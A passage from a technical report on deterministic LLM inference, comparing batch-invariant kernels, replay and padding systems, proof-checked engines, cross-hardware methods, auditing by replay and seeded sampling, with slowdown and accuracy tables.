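*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, describes a way to keep splitting attention across cores where it helps most, using two kernels for decode. The first kernel gives each sequence to one core, which works well until there are too few sequences left to fill every core. With 100 cores and 110 sequences, for example, the last ten would run in a second round while 90 cores sat idle. The second kernel handles that last round by spreading each sequence across several cores, which exchange partial results through fast shared memory.

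DeepSeek's programmers wrote the second kernel to add in the same order as the first. This is possible because rounding depends on which partial sums a kernel forms and how it combines them, not on which core computes them. One core can compute four partial sums in turn and then combine them exactly as four cores would. The server can therefore use whichever kernel is faster at the moment without changing the output.

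For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and gave up split-K in most cases. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that other optimisations match or beat standard split-K in "most major scenarios". It also describes the overhead of batch-invariant decode as negligible, but this is the developer's own assessment and is given without timings. The claim is plausible, since the design removes the main reason for the attention slowdown. Qin and colleagues prove their kernels consistent one at a time and leave a proof for such a pair of kernels to future work.

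### How much slower

Published slowdowns vary widely, partly because sources use different units. If throughput falls by half, the same work takes twice as long, so a "50% loss" and a "100% slowdown" can describe the same result. The table converts the main measurements to time relative to the default mode. The LMSYS figures are for 256 requests, with prompts and answers of equal length. TFLOPS are trillions of floating-point operations per second.

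| Test | Model and hardware | Default | Batch-invariant | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (Thinking Machines Lab) | Triton kernel against cuBLAS | – | about 20% less performance | about 1.25 |
| Matrix multiplication (Gond and colleagues) | Shapes from an MLP in Llama-3.1-8B | 527 TFLOPS | 194 TFLOPS | 2.7 |
| 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens (Thinking Machines Lab) | Qwen3-8B, one processor | 26 s | 55 s | 2.1 |
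| The same with a better attention kernel | Qwen3-8B, one processor | 26 s | 42 s | 1.6 |
| FlashAttention-3, 1,024 tokens (LMSYS) | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 34.7 s | 44.1 s | 1.27 |
| FlashAttention-3, 8,192 tokens (LMSYS) | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 1,438 s | 1,953 s | 1.36 |
| Triton attention, 1,024 tokens (LMSYS) | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 36.9 s | 57.3 s | 1.55 |
| 11 simultaneous requests (Gond and colleagues) | SGLang | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s | 2.2 |

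SGLang's developers report an average slowdown of 34.35% across FlashAttention-3 and another library, FlashInfer, excluding the slower Triton kernels. They compare this with Thinking Machines Lab's slowdown of 61.5%, an increase from 26 to 42 seconds. The two tests used different engines and workloads, so the gap is only a rough measure of progress.

The two results for matrix multiplication differ more than any others, although both teams timed the lab's own Triton kernels. Gond and colleagues attribute their 63% loss to three techniques that cuBLAS uses and the Triton kernel doesn't: split-K, dedicated hardware for moving data, and having some threads fetch data while others calculate. Only split-K conflicts with a fixed order of addition, so much of the 63% is probably due to an unoptimised kernel rather than batch invariance. Implementation also mattered for RMSNorm, where they found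 that a batch-invariant version written in Python was up to seven times slower than the default kernel, while the lab's Triton version was at most 50% slower.

Batch size explains some of the remaining spread. Eleven requests are a small batch, where a ban on splitting costs most, while SGLang's developers ran 256. The test with 11 requests also exposes a problem of fairness. Ten ordinary requests together produced 845 tokens per second, and an eleventh ordinary request raised this to 931. When the eleventh needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415. Each user's rate dropped from about 85 tokens per second to about 38 because of one request. (Gond and colleagues' own system avoids this by replaying only the answers that need it.)

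Both groups of kernel developers expect the slowdown to shrink. Thinking Machines Lab attributes much of its slowdown to an unoptimised attention integration. SGLang's developers, who recommended their deterministic mode mainly for debugging, aimed to bring its slowdown below 20%. They had already sped it up with CUDA graphs, which record a series of kernel launches and replay it as one. On an H100 with 16 requests, this raised deterministic throughput with FlashAttention-3 from 448 to 1,248 tokens per second. Gond and colleagues object that such tuning means writing and maintaining a second set of kernels for each model and type of processor. This objection is stronger for an operator who serves many different models than for a company like DeepSeek, which tunes kernels for its own model and can spread the expense over all its traffic.

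### The current modes of vLLM and SGLang

Neither project's documentation gives a current figure for the slowdown. vLLM's developers still label their mode a beta and warn only that it "may impact performance". The vLLM 0.20.0 release notes report a 2.1% improvement in latency from a fused RMSNorm kernel, which is small compared with the slowdowns in the table.

In a more recent comparison, Qin and colleagues ran vLLM 0.28.0 and SGLang 0.5.19 on an H200, simulating four simultaneous sessions with a coding or document assistant. Each session had six turns, began with a 16,000-token prompt and produced 768 tokens per turn. Vosti finished the sessions 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode or either engine's default. vLLM's batch-invariant mode must therefore have taken more than 1.14 times as long as vLLM's default in the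 best case and more than 2.2 times as long in the worst.

The team attributes SGLang's lead to DeepGEMM and efficient attention kernels. vLLM's batch-invariant mode multiplies matrices with Triton kernels whose large tiles suit prefill better than decode, and decode took up most of the time in these sessions. The ranking might be different for workloads with long inputs and short outputs.

The modes can also rule out other optimisations. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its mode supports reuse of cached prompts with FlashAttention-3 and Triton kernels but not with FlashInfer. vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a list of outstanding work, includes speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute drafts several tokens and the full model checks them together. The developers remark that this "might be hard". A server that depends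 on these techniques could lose more speed than a comparison of kernels suggests.

Model coverage is also uneven. vLLM's developers list the models on which they have validated the mode, and the list doesn't include Gemma3-4B, which failed Qin and colleagues' tests.

### Lost speed and lost capability

These slowdowns don't imply worse answers. Batch-invariant kernels add the same numbers in a different order, so their rounding errors should be about as large as before, and there is no reason to expect them to favour right or wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of number formats supports this indirectly, since average scores were about the same in FP32, which removes far more rounding error than any change of order could.

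Capability can still fall indirectly when time or hardware is limited. At SGLang's average slowdown, a server completes about a quarter less work per hour. An operator who takes a majority vote over 16 answers could generate only about 12 in the same time, and an operator with a strict deadline might have to choose a smaller model. Faster kernels or more processors would remove these losses.

### When the sampler and the trainer agree

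Training is different because the arithmetic can affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a language model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A sampler such as vLLM generates the answers, and a trainer running the same weights recomputes the probability of each token to calculate the update. The sampler and trainer use different kernels, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer.

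Let $\pi_s(y)$ and $\pi_t(y)$ be the probabilities that sampler and trainer give to an answer $y$, and $f(y)$ that answer's contribution to the update. The trainer needs an average over its own distribution but has only the sampler's answers, so the correct formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_s}\!\left[\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\pi_s(y)}\, f(y)\right]$$

The fraction is an importance weight. On-policy training, the simplest kind, leaves it out, which is correct only if both engines compute the same probabilities. Researchers measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_s}[\log(\pi_s(y)/\pi_t(y))]$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the sampler and trainer agree bit for bit, every importance weight is exactly 1 and the divergence is exactly 0. This requires deterministic inference, because a sampler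 whose probabilities vary between runs can't consistently match the trainer's.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this in three runs that trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without correction, the reward collapsed partway through, and the KL divergence spiked at about the same time, around step 318. With importance weights, training went smoothly and the divergence stayed near 0.001, with occasional spikes. With bitwise identical engines, training was also smooth and the divergence was zero throughout.

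This is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse, because training did not collapse when the lab either corrected for the mismatch or removed it. It is weaker evidence that matching the kernels is worthwhile, since importance weights also worked and need no special arithmetic. The lab reports only one run of each kind.

vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports a clearer gain. Its authors trained Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with vLLM as the sampler and TorchTitan as the trainer. Over 100 steps, the run with matching arithmetic reached a higher reward, and did so in fewer steps, than the run without. It was also 2.4 times slower. Some of that may have come from compilation, which the team had to switch off in vLLM to match the trainer. PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) describes a later, compiled version that keeps the bitwise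 match. Generation fell from 262 seconds to 5.4 with CUDA graphs and the capture of the whole model as one graph, and the trainer's work fell from 157 seconds to 17.1 with compilation and batching. These figures reflect several changes at once and do not isolate the price of determinism, but they suggest that early timings included a lot of avoidable overhead.

Larger models are often spread over different numbers of processors for sampling and training, which changes the order of addition and creates another source of mismatch. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents kernels that combine partial sums in one fixed tree, whatever the number of processors.

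The two engines may even use different algorithms. Some newer models replace part of their attention with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. Training and prefill normally compute this summary in parallel chunks, while decode updates it token by token. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) found that the two methods produced differences of up to 0.25 in a layer's output. Using the token-by-token method everywhere made training 4.4 times slower per layer, and using chunks everywhere made decode 36.6 times slower. *IsoExec* instead computes the summary at each chunk boundary, then runs the token-by-token method inside all the chunks at once. This made the results bitwise identical and took 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the usual mix of the two methods, depending on the stage.

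The team used these methods to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, on eight H100 processors. A full training step took 25% longer (1,534 seconds instead of 1,225), and the generation part took 31% longer. The team saw no meaningful improvement in reward over 50 steps.

Fifty steps may be too few to tell, since the uncorrected run at Thinking Machines Lab collapsed only around step 318. But collapse can come much sooner, as in a run Jiang cites by the company Fireworks on the model GLM-5.2, where the reward collapsed around step 20. A safeguard that ignores tokens whose probabilities have shifted too far had discarded about 45% of tokens, while a run with matching arithmetic lost none and stayed stable. The KL divergence in the collapsed Fireworks run was about 0.013, roughly ten times the level in Thinking Machines Lab's corrected run. The benefit of matching kernels probably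 depends on the size of the mismatch, which a team can estimate beforehand with little extra computation by comparing the probabilities its sampler and trainer already compute.

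## Limiting the cost and widening the guarantee

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those from users who don't need repeatable answers. They also don't guarantee the same results on a different type of processor. Builders can reduce the slowdown by keeping the fast kernels and controlling or checking their results. Extending the guarantee to other machines takes different methods, some of which are much slower.

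### Decoding fast and replaying

LLM-42, the system by Gond and colleagues, relies on position invariance, which most fast kernels already have. A kernel may change its order of addition when the batch size changes, but at any one size it usually treats every row alike, so a token's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch. A pass of fixed size is therefore repeatable even with ordinary kernels.

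LLM-42 generates tokens with normal batching and then replays them in passes of fixed size. With a window of four tokens, the loop works like this:

1. The server processes the prompt without batching it arbitrarily with other prompts, which makes the first answer token, A, repeatable.
2. It decodes three more tokens, B, C and D, at full speed alongside whatever else is running.
3. A verifier feeds A, B, C and D through the same model in one parallel pass and computes the token that should follow each.
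4. If the verifier also gets B, C and D, the server commits them, together with the next token, E, which the same pass has produced.
5. If the verifier agrees on B but gets X instead of C, the server commits B and X, discards C and D, and resumes decoding after X.

In either case, the server replaces the window's cached keys and values with the verifier's, because even matching tokens can have slightly different cached values, which could change a later token. Every pass commits at least one new token, so the loop cannot get stuck. Users see only committed tokens.

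Larger windows make checking more efficient, because the processor handles more tokens in parallel, but they waste more work after a mismatch. Recomputation added 6.81% to the work with windows of 32 tokens and 46.41% with windows of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks small windows from several requests together, such as eight windows of 32 tokens.

Requests that don't need determinism skip the check. In the earlier test with 11 simultaneous requests, one of them deterministic, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than SGLang's default mode. The table shows how the median wait for the first token grew with the share of deterministic requests.

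| Requests that need determinism | Wait at 12 requests per second | Wait at 18 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (SGLang default) | 27.0 ms | 29.8 ms |
| 2% | 27.4 ms | 30.2 ms |
| 10% | 27.9 ms | 32.2 ms |
| 20% | 29.3 ms | 40.7 ms |
| 50% | 38.5 ms | 50.7 ms |
| 100% | 45.4 ms | 57.1 ms |
| 100% (SGLang deterministic) | 53.4 ms | 76.2 ms |

LLM-42's performance is less clear when every request needs determinism. Gond and colleagues found that its throughput was higher than that of SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads and 6% lower in the other. *CoRun* reports that LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels in this case. With 256 simultaneous requests and 64-token windows, an average of four windows need checking at every decode step. The reported slowdown comes from the developers of a rival system, but it gives operators with mostly deterministic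 traffic a reason to test LLM-42 before choosing it.

The prototype also can't reuse cached prompts across requests or across turns of a conversation, because its prefill and decode add numbers in different orders. For a chatbot with long conversations, recomputing those prompts could add more overhead than the checks do.

### Checking only the close calls

Most of LLM-42's checks confirm a token that was already right. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed the chosen token at only 0.3% to 1.3% of decode steps, nearly always where the top candidates were close. Their system checks a step only if the gap between the two highest logits is below a threshold:

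$$\ell_{(1)} - \ell_{(2)} < \tau$$

Suppose batching never moves any logit by more than $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the top logit falls by $\varepsilon$ and the second rises by $\varepsilon$, so the top token stays the same if its lead is more than $2\varepsilon$. Otherwise, a deterministic verifier recomputes the step. If the verifier picks a different token, the server uses that token and the verifier's keys and values for that position.

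The table shows the smallest thresholds at which every tested MATH500 output matched the reference. The times are for batches of eight on an Nvidia A6000.

| Model | Threshold | Steps checked | Extra time, MarginGate | Extra time, LLM-42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 | 4.90% | 9.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0 | 18.56% | 29.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 29.15% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
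| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.0 | 15.05% | 23.9% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.0 | 49.50% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

MarginGate saves a lot of time on three of the models and very little on Qwen2.5-7B. On the DeepSeek reasoning model, it was slower than checking everything. Larger batches also reduce its advantage. With 64 requests, MarginGate added 73.6% to the time for Llama-3.1-8B, while LLM-42 added 106.5%.

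MarginGate's guarantee is weaker because nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt. The largest shift Chu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B on their calibration prompts was 0.91, which suggests a threshold of about 1.8. Yet 1.7% of outputs still differed from the reference at a threshold of 2.0, so they raised it to 4.0. They reused the MATH500 thresholds on three other datasets, for which they report the extra time but not how many outputs matched.

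Steps that skip the check also keep cached values from whatever batch they ran in. The logits can therefore vary slightly between runs even when the text is the same, so MarginGate doesn't meet Qin and colleagues' definition, which covers logits. MarginGate may be good enough for a regression test that compares only text.

### Padding the work to a fixed size

CoRun avoids replay by fixing the size of each pass in advance. It runs every prompt alone, so the size of the prefill depends only on that prompt. During decode it always processes the same number of slots, 256 in the main tests, and fills unused slots with dummy tokens. Position-invariant kernels add each request's numbers in the same order every time.

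Some operations need further changes. When attention splits its sum, the split can depend on the lengths of the other requests, so CoRun turns splitting off during decode. It also combines results from several processors in a fixed order and ties random-number state to each request instead of its slot.

One decode step with 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode across three large models and six workloads. The smallest gains came on a trace of real traffic in which a few long answers kept running after the rest had finished, leaving most slots filled with padding. With one active request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once it padded to more than 64 slots.

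Running prompts one at a time also creates a queue. When 256 requests arrived together in one test, the server spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts and decoded nothing. CoRun therefore suits large evaluation runs and reinforcement learning, where many requests need determinism and nobody is waiting for the first word. LLM-42 suits a public service with variable traffic better.

The evidence that CoRun is deterministic is a proof on paper, which assumes position-invariant kernels, and vLLM's short test harness, which all three models passed.

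### Proving an engine deterministic

Tests alone can't prove determinism, so Qin and colleagues wrote Vosti together with a machine-checked proof. One part of the proof covers the engine and the other covers the kernels.

The engine proof treats each GPU operation as a black box whose result for a request depends only on that request's own input. Its main claim concerns the cache. For every position $p$ that the engine has cached for a token history $h$,

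$$\mathrm{kv}[\mathrm{slot}(p)] = f_{\mathrm{KV}}(W, h, p)$$

The left side is the stored key and value, and the right side is what the model would compute with an empty cache. The equation holds at the start because the cache is empty. The proof shows that it stays true whenever the engine admits a request, reuses a cached prompt, discards old values or adds new ones. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler state therefore get the same logits and choose the same token. Their histories still match, so the argument applies again to the next token.

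This claim constrains the engine's design. Vosti finds reusable text by its hash, a short number computed from the text, and then compares the actual tokens, because otherwise two different prompts with the same hash could share cached values.

The kernel proof justifies the black-box assumption. An analyser takes two runs of one kernel, such as one with a request alone and one with the same request in a batch, and pairs up the operations that affect the request's result. A solver then checks that the paired operations come in the same order and have equal inputs. In attention, one run may process extra blocks of later tokens that must not affect the request's result. The analyser proves that these blocks do not change any bit of the running result.

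Some parts are assumed to be correct rather than proved, including the Triton compiler, the processor itself and the translation between the two proofs. The attention proof also assumes that no infinite or undefined values arise, which Vosti doesn't check while running. These gaps make testing worthwhile, and Vosti matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. The guarantee applies to a single processor and does not cover mixture-of-experts or linear-attention models.

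The engine's 14,000 lines of code needed about 65,000 lines of proof, which a computer can check in under a minute. The proof adds no work at run time, so Vosti's speed depends on its kernels. It decodes 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but processes prompts more slowly than either vLLM or SGLang. SGLang's deterministic mode was faster in the simulated assistant sessions, so an operator who wants the proof gives up some speed compared with the best unproved alternative.

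### More or fewer processors

Operators often use tensor parallelism, which splits a large model's matrix multiplications across several processors. Each processor computes part of a sum, so moving from two processors to four regroups the additions, even if every kernel is batch-invariant.

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* solves this by adding numbers in a fixed binary tree. If a sum has eight blocks, the order is always ((1+2)+(3+4)) + ((5+6)+(7+8)). Two processors can take four blocks each, or four processors can take two each, without changing any addition. The same tree sets the order of addition within and between processors. The drawback is that the kernels can no longer use whichever order is fastest for a particular setup.

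Pipeline parallelism avoids the problem by giving each processor whole layers, so no sum is split across processors. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the open model Mistral Small 3 this way on one, two and four A100 processors and got identical outputs.

### Different hardware

Fixing the order of additions in software isn't enough to guarantee identical results across different types of processor. An A100's tensor core adds eight products to a running total in one operation, and other generations may group products differently. Programmers can't change this grouping because it is built into the chip. Nvidia processors also use their own approximations for functions such as exponentials.

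More precise arithmetic makes these differences less likely to matter. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose LayerCast in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the retitled version of their study of number formats. LayerCast stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes for 16-bit weights and 32 for FP32 weights, so LayerCast avoids most of the extra memory for weights, but it doesn't avoid the slower arithmetic. Chu and colleagues measured 133% to 374% more time than BF16 across five models.

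Yuan and colleagues' FP32 results on MATH500 showed that 32-bit arithmetic does not guarantee identical answers either. LayerCast is therefore most useful to researchers who want stable benchmark scores across different machines and can tolerate an occasional mismatch.

Integers avoid the problem because adding them involves no rounding, so the total is the same in any order. The only danger is overflow, when a total becomes too large for its format. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 131,000 such products.

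*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) applies this to whole models. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, produced byte-identical logits on an Apple laptop chip and an AMD server processor, which have different instruction sets. Its top token matched that of the floating-point version at 509 of 512 positions, so the conversion changed about 0.6% of choices on this one short test. Those changes are the same on every machine. Benchmark scores on larger models would show more about how the conversion affects capability. The published speedups compare the method only with its own slower version, so they don't show how fast it is relative to an ordinary GPU server.

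A model advertised as "INT8" or "INT4" doesn't automatically have this property. Many such models store integer weights but convert them back to floating point before multiplying. Cankaya found that one compressed version of Qwen3-8B gave different results on repeated runs with a kernel that used atomic adds, but identical results with another kernel. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) studies byte-identical outputs across several ARM processors, but notes that the outputs would not match under different runtime arithmetic. The whole calculation has to be exact, including the steps that rescale values between layers.

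### Models that route tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer. A small router sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation but gives other requests two more ways to affect an answer.

The first is a capacity limit. In some designs an expert accepts only a certain number of tokens per batch, so a token may not reach its top-ranked expert because other users' tokens have already filled it. This would happen even with exact arithmetic, and batch-invariant kernels can't prevent it. Qin and colleagues conclude that the routing policy itself has to be independent of the batch.

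The second problem is a near-tie in the router, where a rounding difference can send a token to another expert. This changes the result far more than a rounding error normally would. *CoRun* reports that LLM-42 discarded 45.41% of its fast tokens on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, against 24.25% on Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of similar size. Router near-ties are a plausible cause, though a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it. Fixing the arithmetic throughout removes the problem because the router then always gets the same scores.

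CoRun's 256 slots fix the size of the batch, but the number of tokens that reach each expert still depends on the other requests. The expert kernels must therefore also add in the same order however many tokens they receive.

### Replay by an outside auditor

An auditor may want to confirm that a provider ran the model it claims to have run. For this, the server only needs to record enough for someone else to repeat one particular run, even if it doesn't give the same answer every time.

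Cankaya shows that this is possible with ordinary fast kernels. With the same processor type, software, number format and tensor-parallel setup, repeated runs matched bit for bit unless a kernel used atomic adds. A request's results could change with the batch size, but never with the contents of the other requests. The provider would therefore need to log only the batch size as an extra number for each forward pass. A server that splits prompts or reuses cached values would probably have to log those choices too, since both can change the logits.

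The auditor doesn't need the same processor. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four Nvidia processor types on an ordinary CPU. The program includes a 4-gigabyte table of one chip function's results. Most of the tests covered single blocks of Qwen3-4B, but one covered a complete forward pass. Such a program has to imitate every kernel exactly, so each software update could mean more work for the auditor.

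*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that audits results by exact replay. The operator publishes a signed, encrypted log, and anyone can demand a rerun during a challenge period. Because the engine is deterministic on a fixed type of GPU, a single honest checker can expose a false result by checking whether the bytes match.

Without exact replay, the auditor has to accept small differences. If the answer was decoded greedily, the auditor could recompute the logits and accept each recorded token whose logit is close enough to the highest. This should catch a provider that substitutes a much weaker model, because many of its tokens would fall outside the tolerance. But a dishonest provider could still send out a hidden message by choosing among the acceptable tokens.

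Chu and colleagues' measurements indicate how much information this could let through. On Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 1.07 tokens, counting the top token itself, scored within 0.25 of the top score at ordinary steps. A choice between two tokens can carry one bit, so a tolerance of 0.25 would allow at most about 0.07 bits per token, or 70 bits in a 1,000-token answer. That is about nine characters of text, which hardly matters for a customer checking an invoice but could matter over millions of answers. Cankaya, who is concerned with arms-control-style agreements between rival states, notes that statistical checks can limit such a channel but can't eliminate it.

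### Methods compared

The costs below come from different tests and don't form a ranking.

| Method | Scope | Cost | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-42 | Selected requests, under any server load | About 2% of throughput with 1 deterministic request in 11; more as the share rises | Position-invariant kernels; no reuse of cached prompts |
| MarginGate | Text of greedy answers, in varying batches | 9% to 85% more time than BF16 | The threshold holds for new prompts |
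| CoRun | All requests, with varying neighbours and arrival order | Slower than default in most tests; inefficient with few requests | Position-invariant kernels; fixed maximum number of requests |
| Vosti | Logits under any batching, chunking or cache reuse | Slower than SGLang's deterministic mode | Compiler, processor and proof translation are sound; one processor; finite values |
| Tree-based kernels | Different numbers of processors | No freedom to choose the fastest order | Same processor type and software |
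| LayerCast | Different processor types, numbers and batch sizes | 133% to 374% more time than BF16 | Remaining rounding differences rarely change a token |
| Integer inference | Different processor architectures | About 0.6% of top tokens changed in one test | Exact arithmetic throughout; no overflow |
| Logged replay | One recorded run | One logged number per pass, plus the auditor's rerun | Complete log; no atomic adds |
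| Tolerance-based check | One recorded answer, without exact replay | The auditor's rerun | Some hidden choices remain possible |

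## Deciding whether to keep sampling

Once the logits are reproducible, the operator still has to decide how the server picks a token from them. Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. Seeded sampling draws tokens using a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence of random-looking numbers, and records the seed. Unrecorded sampling does the same without saving the seed.

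| Choice | Same answer on replay | Different answers to one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Yes, if the logits are reproducible | No |
| Seeded sampling | Yes, if the logits are reproducible and the seed is the same | Yes, with a new seed |
| Unrecorded sampling | Only by chance | Yes |

Many arguments about determinism treat it as another name for greedy decoding. An operator who accepts this may give up sampling for no reason.

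### How seeded sampling works

The server first turns the logits $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_V$ of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary into probabilities, using the temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

A lower temperature gives the leading tokens a larger share. Many samplers also discard unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable ones, while top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The server then draws each token as follows:

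1. It lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. If "tea" has probability 0.5, "coffee" 0.3 and "water" 0.2, then "tea" covers 0 to 0.5, "coffee" 0.5 to 0.8, and "water" the rest.
2. The generator produces a number between 0 and 1 from its current state, then moves to its next state.
3. The server picks the token whose interval contains that number. For 0.62, this is "coffee".

A replay with the same prompt and seed starts with the same logits and the same first random number, so it picks the same first token. Every later token matches for the same reason.

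Recording the seed doesn't change how often each answer occurs. Over many seeds, the generator's numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30% of them fall in the range assigned to "coffee". *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drawing one token at a time reproduces the model's distribution over whole texts exactly, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. This holds at temperature 1 with no tokens discarded. At other settings, seeded sampling reproduces the distribution those settings define.

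Greedy decoding doesn't preserve the model's distribution, and it may not find the most probable text. Suppose the first token of an answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most likely continuation has probability 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.24, although a text starting with B has probability 0.36.

For seeded sampling, the server needs to keep a separate random number generator state for each request, as in CoRun. Otherwise, another user's request could use up the next number. The seed also has to be long enough. A 32-bit seed allows at most about 4.3 billion different answers to a prompt, which is plenty for a benchmark but far fewer than the number of possible texts.

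The logits must also be reproducible, because a rounding difference shifts the boundaries between intervals. In the earlier example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of "know" was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another. If the interval for "know" comes first and the one for "have" next, a draw between those two values gives "know" in one run and "have" in the other. This happens for about 3.1% of draws, whereas greedy decoding always gives different words for these two runs. Greedy decoding is safer when one token leads clearly, because a small shift doesn't change which token it picks. A random draw can still land near a boundary. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI offered a seed setting but promised only "mostly consistent" results, which would be expected if the seed is fixed but the logits are not.

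### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers and that deterministic inference hides most of that distribution. They say this makes a model look less capable, more certain and safer than it is. Their experiments compare one greedy answer with several sampled answers, usually at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9.

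| Task | How they scored the samples | Greedy result | Sampled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests | Majority vote of 10 | GPT-4o kept 75–84% of its original accuracy | 87–93% |
| Detecting sentiment and sarcasm after a few examples (BESSTIE) | Majority vote of 16 | 8–22 points lower for most models | – |
| Summaries that must meet length and style requirements (InstruSum) | Best of 8 | LLaMA-3 succeeded on 48% | 64% |
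| Mathematical and common-sense reasoning | Solved if any of 16 was correct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill solved 67% | 82% |
| Requests for harmful content | Failed if any of 8 was harmful | DeepSeek-R1-Distill failed on 3% | 28% |

The benefit of sampling depended on the model and the task. On BESSTIE, sampling raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3 70B by at most about 5 points for sentiment and 10 for sarcasm. On SST-2, the sentiment task in GLUE, greedy decoding was slightly more robust than sampling for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Sampling helped most when a model was moderately unsure, and helped little when nearly all samples agreed or were spread almost evenly over the possible labels.

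The numbers themselves are open to serious doubt because it is unclear which results come from running the models. The reasoning table's caption describes its values as "simulated", the safety table's caption refers to "our simulations", and one BESSTIE figure is labeled "Placeholder".

Some figures are also hard to reconcile. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's greedy answers were wrong on 33% of the reasoning questions, and according to the paper, at least one sampled answer was right in nearly a third of those cases. That would be about 10% of all questions, too few to explain a 15-point gain unless the three datasets differed greatly. On InstruSum, the text reports gains of 10 to 13 points for LLaMA-3 and Mixtral-8×22B, but the table implies 16 and 19. It seems best to treat the results as illustrations of the argument until someone replicates them.

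Two of the scoring rules would favour sampling even if the data were sound. The first counts a reasoning question as solved when any of 16 answers is correct, without requiring a way to identify the correct one. On StrategyQA, a dataset of yes/no questions, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99.998% of the time. The second applies to InstruSum, where the team picked the best summary using the same scores that later determined success. One of those scores measures agreement with a human-written reference summary, which a deployed system wouldn't have.

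### When a majority vote helps

The majority votes on GLUE and BESSTIE are fairer because they don't need an answer key. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote of three is correct if all three samples are right or exactly two are:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.6$, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so accuracy rises from 60% to 64.8%. At $p = 0.4$, it falls from 40% to 35.2%. With nine samples, 60% becomes about 73%. Voting therefore raises the chance of whichever answer the model already gives more often, and the gains and losses cancel on a benchmark with equal numbers of 60% and 40% questions.

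A vote can also be right where greedy decoding is always wrong. Suppose a model can begin a problem in three ways. The most likely beginning, with probability 0.4, leads to the wrong answer, so greedy decoding always fails. The other two, with probability 0.3 each, lead to the right answer, so a single sample succeeds 60% of the time and a vote of three succeeds 64.8% of the time. Joshi and colleagues call this a "hidden majority" and report that it was common on BESSTIE when models were moderately unsure.

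The three samples need different seeds, because repeating one seed on reproducible logits gives the same answer three times. An operator can assign seeds 1, 2 and 3 to every request, which makes the whole vote repeatable. Most of the added computation comes from generating three answers instead of one. Generating sixteen answers takes sixteen times the work, far more than the 34% average slowdown that SGLang's developers measured for deterministic kernels.

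### Which objections apply to reproducible arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues treat greedy decoding as the form of deterministic inference that batch-invariant kernels promote. But anyone could rerun all the sampling experiments on such kernels with recorded seeds and expect similar results.

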